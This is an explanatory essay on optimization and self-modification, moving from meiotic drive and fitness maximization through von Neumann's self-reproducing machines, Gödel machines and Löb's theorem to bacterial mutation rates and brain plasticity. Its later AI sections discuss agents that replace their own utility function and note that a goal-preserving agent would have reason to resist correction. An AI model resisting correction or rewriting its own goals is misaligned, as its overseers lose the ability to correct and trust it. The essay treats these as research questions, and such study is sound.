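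Driving genes may be more common than the known cases suggest. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, explain that these genes are easy to miss if every member of a species carries them or if other genes suppress them. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, one such gene can make more than 80% of a male's offspring female, but biologists rarely see this because a modified copy of the gene elsewhere in the genome silences it.

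### Do organisms act as if they were maximizing something?

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to specify when we can treat organisms as if they were maximizing their fitness. His "formal Darwinism" project links the Price equation to the mathematics of choosing the best available option. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* explains that the project's explicit results about maximization rely on further genetic assumptions. Roughly, if every organism already does as well as its options allow, no available variant can spread. If some do better than others, the genes associated with doing better become more common. The claim is only that organisms will look as if their purpose were to maximize fitness, and *The purpose of adaptation* stresses that they need not achieve this perfectly.

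The best option can also depend on what others do. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends thinking of the maximum as the type that spreads best in a population already made up of that type. Wide roots meet this condition because, if the same trend continued until every plant had them, each would leave 0.7 offspring and a narrow-rooted newcomer only 0.3. If every plant had narrow roots, however, each would leave 1.3 offspring.

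Okasha, who also discusses such talk of goals in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), adds a condition he calls unity of purpose. We can usefully treat something as an agent only if its traits serve a single overall goal. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that organisms meet this condition more readily than genes or groups do. A mouse's heart, legs and fur all help it to survive and reproduce, and most of its genes benefit when it does. The *t* haplotype is an exception, since it spreads by disabling half of its carrier's sperm. The mixed groups of altruists fit the condition less well than the mouse does, because what helps the group differs from what helps an individual within it.

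Others find it useful to treat a single gene as an agent. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends asking what a selfish gene is trying to do, as long as we combine the question with formal population genetics. For example, the *t* haplotype damages other sperm with a kind of poison and protects its own with an antidote. It would do badly if recombination separated the two, so we might guess that it tries to keep them together. In fact, several stretches of the chromosome are reversed, which prevents that separation.

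Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a different test. We imagine moving something to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, but genes and most organs don't. Some retrotransposons, pieces of DNA that carry instructions for copying themselves into other parts of the genome, pass if we take the cell as their environment. The *t* haplotype would presumably fail, since it depends on the cell to copy its chromosome. The test identifies candidates for having goals, but selection can also act on differences between things that have no goals.

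People who deny that selection optimizes anything have good objections to the idea that it finds the best possible design or does whatever is best for a population. They can point out that average fitness may fall, as it did in the field, or that the fittest type may be unable to breed true. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people from malaria, but when two people with one copy have children, on average only half of the children have one copy too. They can also object that fitness isn't a goal, just a count of offspring that we make afterwards. But these objections don't rule out that selection can bring populations from many starting points to a few outcomes.

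### How to test whether a design is optimal

The objection about counting offspring afterwards is weaker when we can measure performance in some other way. But good performance does not show what a feature is for. The structure of San Marco in Venice needed spandrels, the surfaces between the arches and the dome, and artists used them for decoration. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared biologists who see a purpose in every feature to someone who thinks the builders made the spandrels to hold the decorations.

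Bialek takes this as a reason to be cautious about optimization in biology, but not to give it up. He asks for a measure of performance, a calculation of its physical limit, and evidence that the problem is hard. If a random arrangement would do almost as well, near-optimal performance does little to explain why the system is built as it is.

One of his cases is H1, a neuron in the fly's brain that responds to movement across a wide field of view. He and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck recorded its response when a pattern jumped by either 0.12° or 0.24°. They could correctly identify the jump from a single response about 75% of the time, although the two jumps differ by only about a tenth of the spacing between the fly's light receptors.

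The physical limit arises because light reaches each receptor as separate photons, at slightly irregular times. Suppose a pattern with contrast C moves by an angle δθ, and the lenses blur it over an angle φ₀. The signal in each receptor then changes by about Cδθ/φ₀. If photons arrive at a rate R for a time τ, the random error in each receptor is about 1/√(Rτ). Comparing the squares of the two and adding up N receptors gives

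signal-to-noise ratio ≈ N(δθ/φ₀)²C²Rτ.

In the experiment, C²Rτ was about 1, and H1 combined signals from about 1,000 receptors. The ratio therefore reaches 1 when δθ is about φ₀/30, or 0.04°. The fly's 0.12° is only three times as large. With the receptors' measured noise included, Bialek finds that H1 performs within a factor of two of the optimum for about the first 30 milliseconds of its response.

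The arrangement of receptors in the human eye is a much weaker case. Bialek and his colleagues calculated how much information an array of receptors captures about natural scenes. A regular grid captured the most, but randomly scattered receptors captured only a few percent less over a wide range of conditions. So we can't infer much about the layout from how well it captures information, and a disordered layout is no evidence that the eye performs badly.

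Even the result for H1 doesn't show that selection was maximizing the precision of the fly's vision. Better vision also takes more energy. Bialek says nobody knows how to weigh the benefits of seeing in dim light against the energy it takes, so it isn't clear what evolutionary theory predicts.

### Which population and which trait?

The mice in the Zurich barn obey the same physical laws at every level of organization, and those laws do not specify how a mouse should be built. Among the sperm of a single carrier, those with the *t* haplotype do better than those without it. Embryos with two copies die, and carrier males do worse when competing with other males over a litter. At each of these levels, we can measure which variant leaves more descendants.

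The choice of trait matters in the same way. The share of altruists in the whole population doesn't determine whether altruism will spread, so in Butterfield's terms the levels don't mesh. In the example, this share rose from 50% to 54%. If both groups had started with 50% altruists and grown equally, and the share in each had fallen by two percentage points, the overall share would have dropped to 48%. To predict whether altruism will spread, we also need to know how the altruists are divided between the groups.

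## How can an optimizer rewrite itself while the laws it runs on stay fixed?

Natural selection produced cats, but cats have had almost no effect on how natural selection works. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky uses examples like this to distinguish the object level (here, animals and plants) from the meta level (mutation, inheritance and selection). The meta level is protected in the sense that its products hardly ever alter it. He compares such a process to someone who jumps from island to island, reaching better and better islands without getting better legs. Human brains are another protected level on this account. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the people who make them have the same basic brain design as the first farmers.

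Yudkowsky then considers an AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code, the instructions its processor runs. Some level would still be protected from change, at first the machine code and later the laws of physics. But he claims that this level "would not contain the dynamic of optimization", so every part that did any optimizing would be open to improvement. He argues that an AI too weak to improve itself would get nowhere, while one that understood its own design well enough would progress in a way unlike anything in Earth's history. He admits that this is reasoning by analogy. He made the argument in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which they and colleagues later published as a book. We can make the claim about the protected level precise, and test it, without settling his forecast.

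### An interpreter that never changes

Let the state of a computer be a pair (p, d), where p is a program and d is the data it works on. A fixed interpreter U takes each state to the next one:

(p, d) → U(p, d) = (p′, d′).

U stands for the machine code, or for physics. As long as the program p stays the same, the data follow one effective rule, fₚ. If the program overwrites part of itself, p changes and so does the effective rule, but U remains the same function.

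Suppose a search starts at position 0 and has to cover 1,023 units. Its program repeats one instruction, "add 1 to the position", so it needs 1,023 steps. A second program also doubles the number inside that instruction at the end of each step. "Add 1" becomes "add 2", then "add 4", and ten steps are enough:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

This program rewrites its own text. But we could instead keep the step size k in a separate memory cell and use the instruction "add k to the position, then double k". The program's text would then never change, but the search would visit the same positions. Either way, the step size is a number in U's memory, like every other part of the program.

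Whether the search modifies itself therefore depends on the level of description. If we describe only the position x and call whatever moves it "the rule", the rule changes at every step. If we describe the position and the step size k together, one fixed rule, (x, k) → (x + k, 2k), covers every step. Even the position alone follows a fixed rule, since each position in the sequence 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, ... is twice the last plus one.

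That last description fails when the search is disturbed. After six steps the search is at 63. If someone moves it back to 0 without changing the step size, it goes to 64 next, whereas the rule "double and add one" gives 1. The step size is therefore a separate part of the state, and it makes sense to put it on the meta level because it determines how the search moves.

There can be more than two layers. A third program also changes the number by which it multiplies the step size, from 2 to 3, then to 4, and so on. Its steps are 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and 5,040, so it passes 1,023 on the seventh. The second layer reduces the number of steps by 1,013, and the third reduces it by three more. In *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*, Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) ask whether the endless novelty of evolution requires three layers,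 with a rule that changes a rule that changes a rule.

Longer steps also skip most positions, which helps only if the problem has the right structure. In an alphabetical list, each entry shows whether the search has gone too far. To find entry 700, the doubling search overshoots on its tenth step, then repeatedly halves the remaining 512 entries in nine more steps, for a total of 19 instead of 700. If the list were in random order, someone would have to check the entries one by one, and changing the step size wouldn't help.

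A protected level does not contain the optimization if changing the program, while leaving U alone, is enough to change the target. Machine code passes this test because it does not favour any particular target, but many protected levels fail it. When a neural network learns, a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the network to reduce its errors on a set of examples. As Adams and colleagues point out, the network changes but the procedure and the data stay fixed from outside. Whatever numbers the network starts with, the procedure pushes it toward fewer errors on the same examples. Natural selection is also a protected level that fails the test, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants.

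### A machine that builds its successor

A program that edits itself while it is running can break before the edit is complete. It could instead make an altered copy and transfer control to it. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* treats the choice as a trade-off between the risk of halting and the risk of creating a rebellious copy.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself, the scheme that Marletto later applied to organisms. In *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, Walker and Davies (2012) explain the difficulty he had to overcome. The machine needs a blueprint of everything it builds. To build a complete copy of itself, it seems to need a blueprint that includes a picture of the blueprint, which must include another picture, and so on forever.

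Von Neumann's solution was to use the blueprint twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy without reading it. His machine has three parts besides the blueprint:

- A constructor, A, builds whatever a blueprint describes.
- A copier, B, duplicates any blueprint.
- A supervisor, C, runs the constructor, then the copier, and gives the new machine its copy of the blueprint.

Let φ(X) be the blueprint for X. A machine A + B + C with the blueprint φ(A + B + C) builds another A + B + C and gives it a copy of the blueprint. The blueprint describes only the machinery, so it doesn't have to contain a blueprint of itself, and another of that one, without end.

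Von Neumann designed the machine for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like Conway's Game of Life, but with 29 possible states for each cell. Here U is the rule for updating the cells, and nothing the machine does can alter it. But if the blueprint also describes some extra device D, the offspring will have D too, and will pass on any change to that part of the blueprint. A change to φ(A) gives the offspring a different constructor, which still runs under U.

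Some self-modifications are much harder than others. Suppose a self-reproducing machine's blueprint uses 01 for a wheel and 10 for an arm, and a change to the blueprint causes the machine to build offspring that read the two codes the other way round. The offspring receive an exact copy of the changed blueprint, so when they reproduce, they will put arms where the wheels should be. The change could work only if something translated the whole blueprint at the same time. So a system can have great difficulty rewriting the part that reads its instructions, even though no physical law keeps that part fixed.

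Living cells fit the scheme only roughly. Walker and Davies note that DNA does not describe a whole cell, and some of the instructions for building one lie in the cell's present state, such as which genes are active. Since von Neumann, researchers have made much simpler machines that reproduce in cellular automata. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) covers loops that reproduce and evolve, and self-reproduction in a reversible automaton, which is closer to physics than von Neumann's automaton.

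### Do rules that depend on the state need new laws?

Walker, Davies and several colleagues argue that in living things, the laws themselves seem to change with the state. They think life may therefore go beyond a program that changes while its interpreter stays fixed.

In *Self-referencing cellular automata*, Pavlic, Adams and colleagues (2014) built a small model of this idea. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Normally the rule stays the same throughout a run. In this model, each new row determines the rule that will update it. The main version splits a row of 24 cells into eight groups of three, and each group sets one bit of the rule according to whether its first and last cells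 differ.

One run settled on rule 44 in the fourteenth generation. Anyone who saw only the later generations would have thought it was an ordinary automaton. Rule 204 leaves every cell unchanged, so a row that selects it stays the same forever, and there are 65,536 such rows. Rule 51 flips every cell. Flipping both ends of a group doesn't change whether they differ, so the new row selects rule 51 again, and the automaton alternates between two rows.

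*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) adds a second row of cells. One row is called the organism, and the other is its environment, which follows a fixed rule. At each step, the model finds every three-cell pattern that is at least as common in the organism as in the environment, relative to each row's length, and flips the matching bit of the organism's rule. In one example, only the pattern 101 meets this condition, and flipping its bit turns rule 30 (00011110) into rule 62 (00111110).

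An organism of w cells has 2ʷ possible rows, so under a fixed rule of its own it must start repeating within 2ʷ steps. Adams and colleagues call a run open-ended if the organism goes longer than that without repeating and no elementary automaton of the same width could have produced its history. For seven-cell organisms, 1.06% of the sampled runs were open-ended when the environment was the same size, and 5.34% were when it was two and a half times as wide. When the organism took its rule from an eight-cell environment, the share fell from 42% at three cells to 0.7% at seven, and random rule changes gave a far smaller share at seven cells. Adams and colleagues describe their approach as a "radical departure" from fixed laws.

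But the procedure that changes the organism's rule never changes. With three cells in each row, there are 8 possible organism rows, 256 rules and 8 environment rows, or 16,384 combinations. One fixed law takes each combination to the next, so the whole system must repeat within 16,384 steps. If the organism's row goes more than eight steps without repeating, this shows only that the row is not the whole state, just as the position was not the whole state of the doubling search. Adams and colleagues say that only part of a system can be open-ended in their sense, and that one should perhaps compare the organism with systems under any fixed rule.

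The automaton of Pavlic and colleagues also has a single fixed law, which maps each of the 2²⁴ possible rows to the next row. The law is unusual because it is not local. A cell's next value depends on the entire row, so a physical version would need some mechanism to read the row and carry the result to every cell. That mechanism would be additional structure governed by the same physics. Similarly, the symbol sequence of Ohmura and colleagues was no longer independent once we included every memory cell in the base.

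### The argument from unreachable histories

Walker and Davies (2016), in *The "Hard Problem" of Life*, give a more general reason to doubt fixed laws. Elementary automata can produce at most 256 × 2ʷ of the possible histories in which a row of w cells never repeats a state, because there are only 256 rules and 2ʷ starting rows.

| Cells | Possible histories | At most this many under the 256 rules |
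|---|---|---|
| 3 | 109,600 | 2,048 |
| 4 | About 57 trillion | 4,096 |

The share approaches zero as the row gets longer, even if each cell can depend on more neighbours. Walker and Davies infer that fixed laws would have to be selected extraordinarily carefully to lead from simple chemistry to life, which they compare to intelligent design. They conclude that we must give up fixed laws for living and conscious systems.

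The count is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. Nearly all of the listed histories are arbitrary sequences of microstates, like a film with its frames shuffled. A vast number of different histories would contain living things, so life doesn't need a particular one. The conclusion depends on whether a simple law produces any such histories from ordinary starting conditions. The Game of Life shows how much a simple law can allow, since its rule takes two sentences to state and its patterns include working computers.

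The proposed remedy faces the same problem. If the rule depends on the state in some definite way, the rule and the state together follow a fixed law, and that law produces a vanishingly small share of the possible histories of the larger system. If instead the dependence changes with time, something has to determine how it changes. Walker and Davies reject an endless series of laws that govern other laws, because it only moves the question to the next law.

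Elsewhere their claims are more modest. They want a description that is state-dependent but "effective" and consistent with the underlying physical laws, and they acknowledge that there is no compelling evidence that any fundamental law changes with time. Their earlier paper leaves open whether information is a fundamental cause or only an effective one. A new fundamental law would presumably make some particles in a cell move in ways that known physics doesn't predict. These models give no evidence of that and need only new effective rules.

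This leaves the question of how a structure can maintain the rule it follows. In 2024 Adams and colleagues approached it through constraints. A defect in a crystal persists because removing it would mean rearranging the whole crystal, although no fundamental law mentions defects. A cell's membrane keeps the cell's contents together, and the contents keep repairing the membrane. "These molecules stay inside" is an effective rule that holds only while the processes it makes possible continue. When the cell dies, the rule stops holding, but the laws of physics do not change.

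### Is the bottom level neutral among targets?

Yudkowsky's claim requires that the bottom level not favour some targets over others. Janzing (2010) gives one way to make this exact in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* He calls a cellular automaton physically universal if we can carry out any transformation of the contents of any finite region by preparing the cells outside it and then waiting. The controller is also made of cells, so its hardware and software are both part of the state.

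The definition requires more than being able to put any pattern into a region. A rule that moves every cell's contents one place to the right lets us do that, because we can lay the pattern out to the left and wait for it to arrive. But we can't make the region's new contents depend on its old ones, for example by swapping 0s and 1s, because the old contents move away. Janzing did not know whether any automaton was physically universal. Luke Schaeffer later constructed one in two dimensions, and *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015) presents one in one dimension.

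In such a world, nothing can change the law, but no finite structure is permanently protected. If a wall could withstand anything outside it, no preparation of the surroundings would remove it, and the law would not be physically universal. Machine code is less protected than the law. A program can't alter the processor it runs on, but a person with the right tools can, and so in principle could a program that controlled those tools.

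A law can allow every target and still make some of them take far more time or preparation to reach than others. *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2017) considers how long a transformation takes and how much of the surroundings has to be in the right state. It also requires repeated operations to run from a single preparation. This condition is demanding, and the two-bit controller, for instance, does not meet it because it needs a fresh blank bit each time.

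Every program also faces limits that no rewrite can remove, including how fast effects can spread. In the automata that Janzing considers, an influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so nothing could travel 1,023 cells in ten steps. The doubling search still succeeds because its position is a ten-digit binary number in memory rather than a physical location. Real computers have a similar limit, since light travels only about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles per second.

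Energy also limits how an optimizer can rewrite itself. Replacing a one-megabyte program without keeping the old one erases about eight million bits. By Landauer's bound, this releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of heat at room temperature. The amount is tiny, but a computer in a sealed box that kept replacing its program would eventually run out of blank memory and cold places to send its heat.

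The starting state also limits which states a system can reach. A closed system keeps its total energy, so it can never reach a state with a different amount. Under a reversible law with finitely many states, the states also form separate loops, and a system stays on the loop where it starts. Walker and Davies are right that "you can't always get there from here", but this doesn't show that the laws must change.

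Some limits come from mathematics. A program that sorts a million items by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. Better programs make far fewer, but none can always succeed with fewer than about 18.5 million, because the items can start in 1,000,000! different orders and each comparison can at best halve the number still possible. Rewriting this program can therefore reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of at most about 27,000. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys types of self-improving software and analyses how the limits of computation restrict them.

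Yudkowsky's premise holds in a restricted form. Machine code and physics limit how fast and how far any program can move toward its target, but they don't supply the target or preserve it when the program rewrites itself, so only the program can keep the same target from one version to the next.

### Rewriting only on a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict method for self-rewriting in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine runs two processes. One acts on the world, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the computer, the machine's initial program, its environment and its utility function, which scores each possible future by how desirable it is. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching now to a specific new program has higher expected utility than keeping the old one. The new program can differ in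 any respect, including how it searches for proofs.

Suppose the search with steps of one unit still has 600 units to go, and installing the doubling program would take 50 steps. Switching would let the machine finish in 60 steps in total instead of 600. If the machine gains utility by finishing early, it can prove that the switch is worthwhile. With only 30 units to go, switching would take longer than continuing, so if the axioms are true, no such proof exists.

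If the machine keeps its old program, it can still look for a better replacement later. So a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting is not worthwhile, and Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal, given its axioms. These proofs rely on axioms about the computer, so controlled self-modification depends on the fixed law. If the interpreter changed unpredictably, the machine could prove nothing about what a new program would do.

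The guarantee covers only rewrites that the machine can prove are improvements. Many useful rewrites may have no proof, or none short enough to find in time, so the machine keeps its current program. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, even a rewrite proven to be an improvement can make things worse.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof becomes harder to use when the new program will make decisions by proof as well. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Imagine a program that takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same policy and uses the same T. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't yet know what they will be. It therefore needs a general principle,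 for every action a:

if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

Although the program already relies on T, a reliable T cannot prove this principle. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, whenever T proves a statement of the form "if T proves S, then S", it also proves S. So if T proved the principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including cutting off the computer's power. The program therefore can't approve its successor in this way.

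An optimizer can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor faces the same problem, so its own successor has to use an even weaker system. A program that starts five levels up can have only five generations of successors.

Trusting successors too readily causes a different problem. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2014) show how a machine that has to press a button at some point could put it off forever. Each version proves that the next one will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself.

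These results don't rule out programs that rewrite themselves safely. The doubling search causes no problem, because we can list its ten steps in advance. The difficulty arises when a program requires proof about a successor whose choices it can't predict. Such a program could rely on good evidence instead, as people do when they delegate to someone more skilled. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) develops one part of this alternative, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The method comes to treat its own later estimates as reliable. Evidence can be wrong, however, so a program that rewrites itself thousands of times needs each rewrite to be very reliable. If each rewrite had a one in a thousand chance of corrupting the target, the target would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

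### Which agents keep their utility function?

Even a program that could foresee all the effects of a rewrite would not necessarily keep its target. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would generally try to preserve their goals, because a later version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues (2016) tested this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

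A program that builds walls might have a utility function that returns the number of walls standing tomorrow. It can keep this function and build ten walls, or replace it with one that always returns 1,000. After the replacement, building walls would no longer increase its utility.

| The agent evaluates the future | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| With whatever function it will have by then | 10 | 1,000 |
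| With its present function, ignoring how replacement would change its behaviour | 10 | 10 |
| With its present function, allowing for that change | 10 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues call these agents hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its function and replacing it, so it may replace it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep it, and Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent makes no changes that matter according to its present utility function. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for realistic agents, but not for everything that pursues a goal.

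The result concerns deliberate changes and assumes the agent calculates their consequences perfectly. A realistic agent might also guard against accidents, for example by keeping spare copies of its utility function. But if an accident changes the function, the agent will evaluate the future with the new one and protect that instead. Something similar happened to the two-headed flatworms, which kept regrowing two heads after the octanol was gone. Preserving a target is no advantage if the target was wrong to begin with, because a realistic agent would have a reason to resist correction.

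*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in agent foundations, questions the assumption of perfect calculation. An agent in the real world is made of the same material as everything else and is much smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of the world or of itself. The overview treats self-improvement as a form of delegation, in which the agent hands its task to a more capable successor. If the agent could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would be no more capable than the agent. So the agent has to trust its successor without being able to predict all its choices, and nobody has a general account of when that is reasonable.

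Keeping the utility function unchanged may not be enough either. Suppose the owners of the building program want a comfortable house, and the number of walls is only a rough proxy for comfort. A weak program that maximizes walls might build something close to an ordinary house because its search finds no design with more walls. After improving its own search, it might find a way to fit hundreds of thin walls on the same plot, leaving no space for rooms. The utility function would be unchanged, but the program would now reach a different target set.

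## Which parts of the optimizers we know have been rewritten?

In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed that natural selection and human brains had both run on almost entirely protected meta levels, with a few exceptions such as DNA and sex in evolution, and writing and science in human thought. Biologists have watched bacteria change their own mutation rates, and programmers have built software that edits its own code. In both cases, the way new variants arise has changed a good deal, but the test that determines which variants succeed has stayed the same. Neuroscientists disagree about how far a brain can reassign its parts, and the answer for brains depends on which structures we count as part of the meta level.

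### Cells, DNA and sex

Variants with more descendants become more common, and organisms can't change that. They can change how new variants arise and how offspring inherit them, as in all of Yudkowsky's exceptions in evolution. Cells hold genes together, so genes that work well in combination can spread as a set. DNA separates stored information from the machinery that uses it, like the blueprint in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. Sex combines genes from different parents.

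To see what sex adds, suppose that 1% of a population of single-celled organisms carry one helpful mutation and another 1% carry a different one. If the cells only divide, no cell will have both until one mutation happens again in a cell that has the other. Now suppose the cells mate at random, and each offspring gets each gene from either parent with equal probability. The two kinds of carrier meet in 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all matings, and a quarter of their offspring inherit both mutations. That is one offspring in 20,000, or 50 in a population of a million, after one generation.

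Laboratory evidence supports the idea that such changes speed up the search. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) cites studies of *E. coli*, which normally reproduces by dividing. In these studies, populations engineered to exchange genes and mutate more often adapted faster than ordinary ones.

### Bacteria that mutate faster

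Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) shows meta-level changes that nobody engineered. In 1988, Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and they have lived ever since in flasks with a limited food supply. Most of them have now passed 80,000 generations, according to the Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*.

By generation 50,000, six of the twelve populations had become "hypermutators", according to LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*. Mutations had disabled genes that repair DNA or break down molecules that damage it, and the rate of single-letter mutations had risen roughly a hundredfold. The original strain had about 0.0005 of these mutations per cell per generation (10⁻¹⁰ for each of 5 million letters). A hundredfold increase makes this 0.05, so about 95% of a hypermutator's offspring still have no new single-letter mutation. But harmful mutations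 are much more common than helpful ones, and the faster rate reduces the cell's fitness by about 1%.

Most hypermutators therefore die out. Mutations keep producing new ones, however, so at any time perhaps 0.05% of the cells in a normal population are hypermutators. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next helpful mutation that takes over the population. Together, they have about a 5% chance of producing it (0.05% × 100). If one of them does, its broken repair gene spreads along with the helpful mutation, because without sex the two stay together. The chance that this happens at least once in 14 takeovers is

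1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

Once hypermutators make up half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next winner will be one of them, so they are hard to displace.

This explanation doesn't require selection to favour a better way of searching. Maddamsetti and Grant also think the broken repair genes probably spread because of helpful mutations next to them, not because of any benefit of their own. They note that biologists still debate whether selection ever adjusts mutation rates for the sake of later evolution.

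A high mutation rate becomes less useful as a population runs out of large improvements, and avoiding harmful mutations can eventually matter as much as the improvements that are left. Wielgoss and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, studied an LTEE population in which a mutation had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two separate lineages later acquired mutations in another gene that lowered the rate by 40 to 60%. This cut the fitness lost to harmful mutations from about 1% to 0.5%. Returning to the original rate would have removed the remaining loss too, but left the cells with only about a fiftieth as many helpful mutations.

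Maddamsetti and Grant found that mutation rates later fell in three of the six hypermutator populations. In one of them, the rate fell because a disabled DNA repair gene started working again. The gene normally contains a six-letter sequence three times in a row, and the enzymes that copy DNA easily add or drop such repeats. A change in the number of repeats had disabled the gene by generation 2,250, and a change back to three restored it. The restored version had taken over the population by generation 42,250, and the mutation rate returned to roughly its original level.

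*Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* describes a separate experiment in which mutation slowed down even though the broken gene stayed broken. The strain had lost part of a DNA repair gene, and within 1,500 generations some of its descendants mutated more than 35 times less often. The paper suggests that this too was a side effect, for example of traits that helped the cells grow and also reduced chemical damage to their DNA.

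In three of the other six LTEE populations, pieces of mobile DNA began to insert into new places more often. So nine of the twelve populations changed how they produce variation within a few decades, without anyone intending it. This is strong evidence against the idea that evolution hardly ever alters its own meta level.

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that these are changes of speed, mostly due to broken genes, and that none of them compares with the invention of sex. A higher mutation rate isn't reliably better, either. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* finds that too much mutation holds adaptation back. In a population without sex, lineages with different helpful mutations also compete with each other, so many of those mutations are lost.

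Selection did not change in any of the flasks. A hypermutator, like any other variant, can spread only by leaving more descendants. The protected part of evolution is therefore smaller than Yudkowsky's description suggests, but it includes selection, which determines the direction of the search.

### Does the brain rewrite itself?

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay objected that brains don't stay the same while they learn. The reader argued that the brain modifies itself down to the equivalent of machine code, and that we don't notice because the conscious mind has no access to that level. The reader's examples included London taxi drivers, blind people who read Braille with their visual cortex, and blind people who learn to find their way by echoes. The reader also asked which structure in the brain was supposed to be protected.

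London taxi drivers have to memorize the layout of thousands of streets. In 2000 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported that the back of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, was larger in licensed drivers than in other people, and the front was smaller. In 2011 Katherine Woollett and Maguire reported that the back part had grown in trainees who qualified, but not in those who failed. These studies are good evidence that learning changes the brain's structure. They don't show that the hippocampus came to be used for a new kind of task, since it is involved in navigation in everyone.

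The ferret experiments seem to show a more radical change. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into a pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does. In a later study, rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They could still recognize lights without the normal visual pathway, but largely lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

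In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that none of the well-known cases of supposed reorganization shows a part of the brain taking on a truly new function. They set three conditions for reorganization: the area must receive a new input, it must perform a computation it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and both must matter for behaviour.

Surgery gave the rewired ferrets' auditory cortex a new input, and its response to angled lines looks like a new computation. But the behavioural test required the ferrets only to detect a light, which they could do without telling angles apart. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the auditory cortex used a general ability to detect signals on input from a new source. The auditory and visual areas also have a similar basic layout, and the original researchers suggested that both perform much the same operations on whatever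 input they get.

Several studies have found activity in the visual cortex when blind people read Braille. In one, magnetic pulses that disrupted this area doubled reading errors. Makin and Krakauer find this suspicious because the pulses did more harm there than over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, and the visual cortex could hardly have become more important for touch than the touch area. Pulses to the visual cortex disrupt blind people's processing of word meanings too, so the reading errors may not come from a problem with touch. The effects of the pulses can also spread to other areas.

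They also point to similar responses in people who can see. Some of the more advanced visual areas respond to touch and sound in everyone, and sighted people who learned Braille used a "visual" word area when they read with their fingers. Children as old as 12 who gained sight through cataract surgery could see something immediately and were susceptible to a common visual illusion. This would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. However, some of these children may have had a little sight before the operation, which would make them weaker evidence.

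Experiments on deaf cats fit this account particularly well. One auditory area helps hearing cats locate sounds. When researchers cooled this area, cats that had been deaf since shortly after birth became much worse at locating things by sight, but hearing cats did not. In the deaf cats, the area seems to still help locate things, but through sight instead of hearing.

Makin and Krakauer's claim that reorganization does not occur at any age depends partly on their strict definition of it. By a looser definition, an auditory cortex that guides responses to light has clearly changed its function. Their evidence better supports the claim that such changes stay within narrow limits. Those limits come from what they call a structural blueprint, the arrangement of cells and connections that largely determines what each area can compute. Experience can strengthen or weaken connections within this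 blueprint throughout life.

This blueprint is close to what Yudkowsky counts as protected, the basic brain design we share with the first farmers. The reader who objected did not accept that any part of the brain is fixed, and said the only barrier was the conscious mind's lack of access. Makin and Krakauer's review therefore supports Yudkowsky more than his critic.

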